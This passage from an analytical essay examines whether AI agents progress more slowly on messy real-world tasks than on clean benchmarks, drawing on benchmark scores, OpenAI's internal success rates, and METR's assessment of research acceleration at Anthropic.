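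| Not purely automatic scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No provided verification mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real-life source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information seeking required | No: the brief and files are complete | No: the request gives the full context | Yes: agents gather context |
| Difficult counterfactuals | No | No | Sometimes, as in the pilot experiment |
| **Typical messiness score** | **4** | **4** | **5 or 6** |

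METR's own tasks averaged 3.2, and the import scored 8. By this count, a typical paid project is only slightly messier than a typical METR task, but its points come from different kinds of messiness. People judge the results of all the paid projects, but of almost none of the tasks in METR's original suite. The paid-project benchmarks are therefore good evidence about that one kind of messiness and poor evidence about most of the others.

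Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's requests are unusually precise, since people at work often have to figure out what the task is. When the researchers removed some context from the requests, performance got worse.

### Why percentages can't be compared directly

The significance of a ten-point gain in success rate depends on where an agent starts. Going from 2% to 12% multiplies its successes by six, going from 50% to 60% increases them by a fifth, and an agent that starts at 95% can't gain ten points.

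The scores also measure different things. Epoch AI's 65% is the share of requirements met, although none of the tasks were completed acceptably. GDPval's 47.6% is the share of comparisons in which the agent won or tied. The choice of measure matters even within one benchmark. Anthropic reports two scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the share of requirements met rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%, but the Elo rating, which is based on side-by-side comparisons of the models' work, rose by 116 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means the newer model's work would beat the older model's in about two comparisons out of three. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that higher scores on such benchmarks don't reliably show that a system has become better at real work.

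Log-odds solve the problem of floors and ceilings, though not the problem of what the scores count:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate. The log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. For the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the rise over 13 months was

ln(0.413 / 0.587) − ln(0.025 / 0.975) = −0.35 + 3.66 ≈ 3.3

The odds of success grew about 27-fold. The same rise would take a benchmark score from 50% to 96.5%, or from 90% to 99.6%. The starting score rests on only six projects, so the estimate is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 2.5 to 4.2 for the rise in log-odds.

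Progress also looks much steadier in log-odds than in percentage points. It seems to have accelerated sharply in percentage points, with gains of 13 points between October 2025 and mid-2026 and 25 points in the roughly four months after that. In log-odds, the gains were 2.0 and 1.3, or about 0.25 and 0.33 per month.

### Paid projects and clean tasks over the same period

METR's time horizon provides a clean counterpart for the same 13 months. In METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length by β. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and METR's typical β of 0.6, the rise is

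0.6 × 13 / 3.6 ≈ 2.2

Agents therefore seem to have improved faster on paid projects than on METR's clean tasks, with a rise of 3.3 against 2.2. But the difference depends on the value of β and the start date. With a β of 0.9, the rise on METR's tasks would also be about 3.3. Manus produced most of its work in June 2025, four months before the paper appeared, and counting from June gives 17 months of progress on METR's tasks and a rise of 2.8. The extra time, money and tools that agents received on the index could easily account for the remaining difference.

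The index's rise shouldn't be converted into doublings of a time horizon. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index doesn't fall as projects take people longer, and may rise slightly. Professionals can transcribe music quickly, but the agents couldn't do it, while they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The time a project takes people may still predict its difficulty for agents within one kind of work, but not across such a varied set.

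Comparing two models on several benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around 1 September 2026 (Latent Space, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The increases below occurred over those ten weeks.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | academic questions | 65.6% | 74.2% | 0.4 |
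| OSWorld 2.1 | operating a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% | 0.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | programming | 56.3% | 69.9% | 0.6 |
| AutomationBench | business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 0.8 |
| Remote Labor Index | freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 1.2 |
| Chartography | reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% | 1.2 |
| RoboDojo Sim | controlling simulated robots | 27.6% | 64.9% | 1.6 |

Scores on the index rose two to three times as much as scores on the exam, computer-use and programming benchmarks. Scores on AutomationBench, made by the automation company Zapier, also rose more than scores on those three. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* describes real business automation as messy, with steps that cross several systems and departments. On this evidence, agents are improving no more slowly on benchmarks drawn from real work than on the others.

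A better explanation for the index's large rise is that Fable 5.2 sees and handles shapes better. It improved just as much at reading charts and even more at controlling simulated robots, and neither tests how well it handles vague requests or demanding clients. Anthropic also describes it as its best model for 3D design, hardware and motion. Much of the index is this kind of work, and in 2025 agents often failed because they couldn't inspect what they had made. A model with better vision would complete many more of these projects even if it were no better at working out what a client wants.

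The automation rate has risen well above its 2025 level, even though people judge the results by standards that nobody has fully written down. The comparison is still evidence against the pessimistic prediction that agents can improve quickly only where a program checks the answer. It doesn't show how agents would cope with a client who changed the brief halfway through, because the index gives every agent a fixed brief.

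## Records of agent use inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies give agents whatever work they need done that day, often in code that outsiders have never seen, and they can change the requirements partway through a task. Records of this use come from the messiest setting anyone has measured, but they are harder to interpret than benchmark results because both the tasks and the agents change from month to month.

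The most detailed records come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still do badly. The table shows how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For the shorter tasks, the rate counts only work finished without human intervention.

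| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI had described its method on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), a first report with the same main title. The company used an AI agent to examine researchers' sessions with coding agents and classify the outcomes. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, but did not measure how long anyone took. The records cover most use of coding agents across the research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The November figures appear to continue this series.

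The September success rates exclude every task whose outcome was unclear. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The unclear tasks are probably among the messiest. The supplier import, for example, would be unclear until the end of the month.

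Human help also complicates the figures. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting only unaided successes would therefore cut the success rate by more than half. But some of the agents might have succeeded without help, since researchers usually correct an agent as soon as they see it going wrong instead of waiting to see if it recovers.

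### Checking training runs and writing inference code

OpenAI's agents are much better at some kinds of research work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model to produce answers. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this difference would match the drop in success from making a task about 16 times longer on METR's curve, compared with five times longer for the largest effect in the controlled experiments.

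Messiness doesn't obviously explain this difference. A program can check whether new inference code is faster than the old code and gives the same answers, so this work may be easier to verify than many other research tasks. But it requires specialised knowledge, and the new code has to fit into a large system. Either could make the work hard for agents.

Agents also do well at some messy work. In September, OpenAI's staff said that agents excelled at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, where much of the difficulty is finding out what is wrong. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main help channels also declined, and the questions apparently did not move to another channel run by people. This evidence is indirect, since people may stop asking colleagues for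 help before the agents' answers are as good as their colleagues' answers.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

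### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used the internal records to argue that charts like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do. In November, Naam compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length they complete at the same rate inside OpenAI and Google. Two months earlier, Naam had given a sceptic's view of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

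The benchmark-based time horizons start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. One can estimate a model's horizon on METR's scale from its ECI score, using the relationship between the two in models that have both a score and a measured horizon. Naam compared such estimates for the companies' models with the internal horizons and got ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

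Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark-based horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It says that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

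OpenAI's published success rates lead to a figure close to twelve minutes, even though agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Success falls to 35% in the next length band. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. Fitting METR's curve to these two points gives β = 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The curve is unusually flat, so success reaches 80% only on very short tasks.

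This reconstruction extends the curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest task in either band, and small errors in the success rates change the result a lot. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam cites the slow rise of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon from June to October as evidence that the gap is growing. The same reconstruction for March and October shows that whether the gap is growing depends on how one measures progress.

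| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Success in the two bands, with β fixed at METR's typical 0.6 | 23% and 13% | 46% and 35% | 3.6 months |

METR's recent doubling time for its own tasks is also 3.6 months, so if the slope of the curve is fixed, agents at OpenAI improved just as fast as agents on METR's clean tasks. If the slope can change, the 80% horizon barely grew, because the curve became flatter.

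A flatter curve could mean that agents have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. That difference would matter to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. For example, an agent might now complete a project that was once too hard for it but still fail as often as before because it doesn't know some unwritten rule. Impossible tasks, errors in the estimated human times or a change in what researchers delegate could also flatten the curve.

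### Objections to the size of the gap

Naam responds to the objections that ECI may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index probably doesn't explain most of the gap. At METR's usual ratio, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours. METR's estimate for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is about a work week, close to the top of that range. Both figures are uncertain, but the index would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 to remove the gap completely.

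A lead by Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work inside OpenAI and Google. Fable 5.1 came out at about the date of Naam's estimate. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, Anthropic is also probably getting a larger engineering speed-up than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. But the ratios of 33 and 41 use benchmark estimates for the models concerned, so Anthropic's lead can't explain them.

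Impossible tasks could matter much more. A researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, or to fix a fault in a system that the agent has no permission to change. METR's tasks are much less likely to be impossible, since people have completed most of them. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them.

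Removing the fifth of tasks assumed to be impossible from the reconstruction raises October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. It also shortens the doubling time from 19 months to 6, because a fixed share of impossible tasks lowers high success rates more than low ones. OpenAI's figures don't show how many tasks were impossible, so one in five is only an illustration.

METR and OpenAI may also define human time differently. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who know its code. METR found that newcomers to its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. If the same ratio applies here, twelve minutes of a researcher's time would correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours of a newcomer's.

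The table shows how each change would affect the comparison with OpenAI on its own.

| Comparison | Benchmark-based horizon divided by OpenAI's internal horizon |
|---|---|
| Naam's calculation at 80% success | 33 |
| Reconstruction at 50% success | 12 to 18 |
| Reconstruction at 80%, if one in five tasks is impossible | 9 |
| Naam's calculation, if OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the code | 2 to 7 |

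Some biases work in the opposite direction. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably removes many of the tasks that agents find hardest. Researchers are also unlikely to delegate work that they expect an agent to get wrong, whereas METR's agents can't avoid difficult tasks in this way. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text OpenAI's coding agents produced. The gap may therefore be larger for everything a researcher does than for what researchers delegate.

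### When the mix of tasks changes

Researchers delegate different work as agents improve, and this can itself change the success rate. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain OpenAI's rising success rates.

Suppose agents succeed on 79% of training-run checks and 25% of inference tasks, and researchers delegate only these two kinds of work. If checks make up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers start delegating more checks, so that checks make up half of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of work.

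The overall success rate can also fall while agents improve at both kinds of task. Suppose their success rate rises from 70% to 79% on checks and from 15% to 25% on inference code, but the share of checks falls from 60% to 40% because researchers trust agents with harder work. The overall success rate then falls from 48% to 47%.

According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the agents' success rate. The mix of work also changed. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. Agents seem to do well at these tasks, so this change would tend to raise the success rate.

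Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because tasks of the same length can differ in messiness. A three-hour task in March might have been a clearly described change to one file, while a three-hour task in October might have been a much messier investigation into why an experiment failed. OpenAI's agents improved faster than the success rates suggest if researchers moved towards messier work, but more slowly if researchers instead learned which three-hour tasks agents could handle.

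### Faster research at Anthropic

Naam's argument seems to conflict with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

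METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

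METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would still be progressing at nearly 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

The shape of the trend is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suggested that one large jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. In that case, less of the improvement would come from AI steadily speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

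Outsiders can't check most of the case for acceleration. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not show whether the case is right.

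An earlier report shows how much the public's picture of AI's effect on research can depend on what the company publishes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

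### Why research can speed up when agents often fail

An agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours, and it takes d hours to explain the task to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the researcher otherwise does the whole task by hand, the researcher spends on average

expected hours = d + (1 − p) × T

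Delegating a task saves time when the agent's success rate, p, is greater than d/T, where d is the time the researcher spends explaining the task and checking the result, and T is the time the task would take without the agent. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to explain and check, the break-even success rate is 17%. At OpenAI's March rate of 23%, the researcher saves about 11 minutes per task. At October's 46%, the saving is 53 minutes, almost five times as much, although the success rate only doubled. If failed attempts do half of the work, the researcher spends an average of 1.3 hours per task at the October rate, instead of three.

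A low success rate matters more when errors are expensive or hard to notice. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that low reliability isn't catastrophic for much AI research, since people usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects. Researchers can discard a failed experiment much more easily than a company can take back wrong orders it has sent to customers.

Researchers can also run several agents at once. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, but OpenAI probably wouldn't allow such heavy use if staff found the agents useless.

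The two companies also measure different things. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share is weighted by human working time and partly based on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A company could have a high success rate but delegate very little, or delegate a lot and often have to correct the agents.

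OpenAI's success rates are harder to reconcile with the largest estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Training compute also drives progress, so if AI speeds up only the development of better algorithms, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Developing them takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If these two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Using a range of two to three for algorithms, Cotra gets four to nine for labour. Since new ideas become harder to find, Cotra suggests that the labour figure today may be about ten.

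Saving half the time on each delegated task falls far short of a tenfold speed-up. The gap may exist because Anthropic's agents are much better than OpenAI's, or because agents do valuable experiments that nobody would have done by hand. The model may also overstate the speed-up. An algorithmic speed-up of 2.5 requires labour to be 6.3 times as fast if labour has a weight of 50%, but only 3.7 times as fast if its weight is 70%. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

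Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelvefold, but this adds little support. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR's previous research also showed that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even a real doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress would be weak evidence about messy work, because METR measured that rate on well-specified tasks. Faster research could widen the trend gap if researchers use the extra speed mainly to improve models on tasks that a program can grade, or narrow it if they use the speed to develop better ways of training models on work that requires judgment.

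### What company records can reveal about a trend gap

Internal records can show whether researchers are getting more finished work from agents, and OpenAI's researchers clearly are. The records can also reveal areas, such as inference code, where agents are weaker than their average suggests. But they can't show whether agents improve more slowly on messy work than on clean work unless the tasks stay comparable over time.

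A company could solve much of this problem by saving a random sample of researchers' requests, with the code as it was at the time, and giving the same requests to each new model. The researchers who made the requests could judge the results, mark the tasks that proved impossible and estimate how long the others would have taken to do themselves. If the same models also attempted METR's tasks, the company could compare progress on the two sets without the mix of tasks changing from model to model.

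Such a test would still miss some of the messiness of real work. Replaying a saved request can't reproduce a researcher changing the goal after seeing the first result, or a colleague answering the same question differently on different days. Old requests would also leave out work that researchers delegate only once agents are good enough to attempt it.
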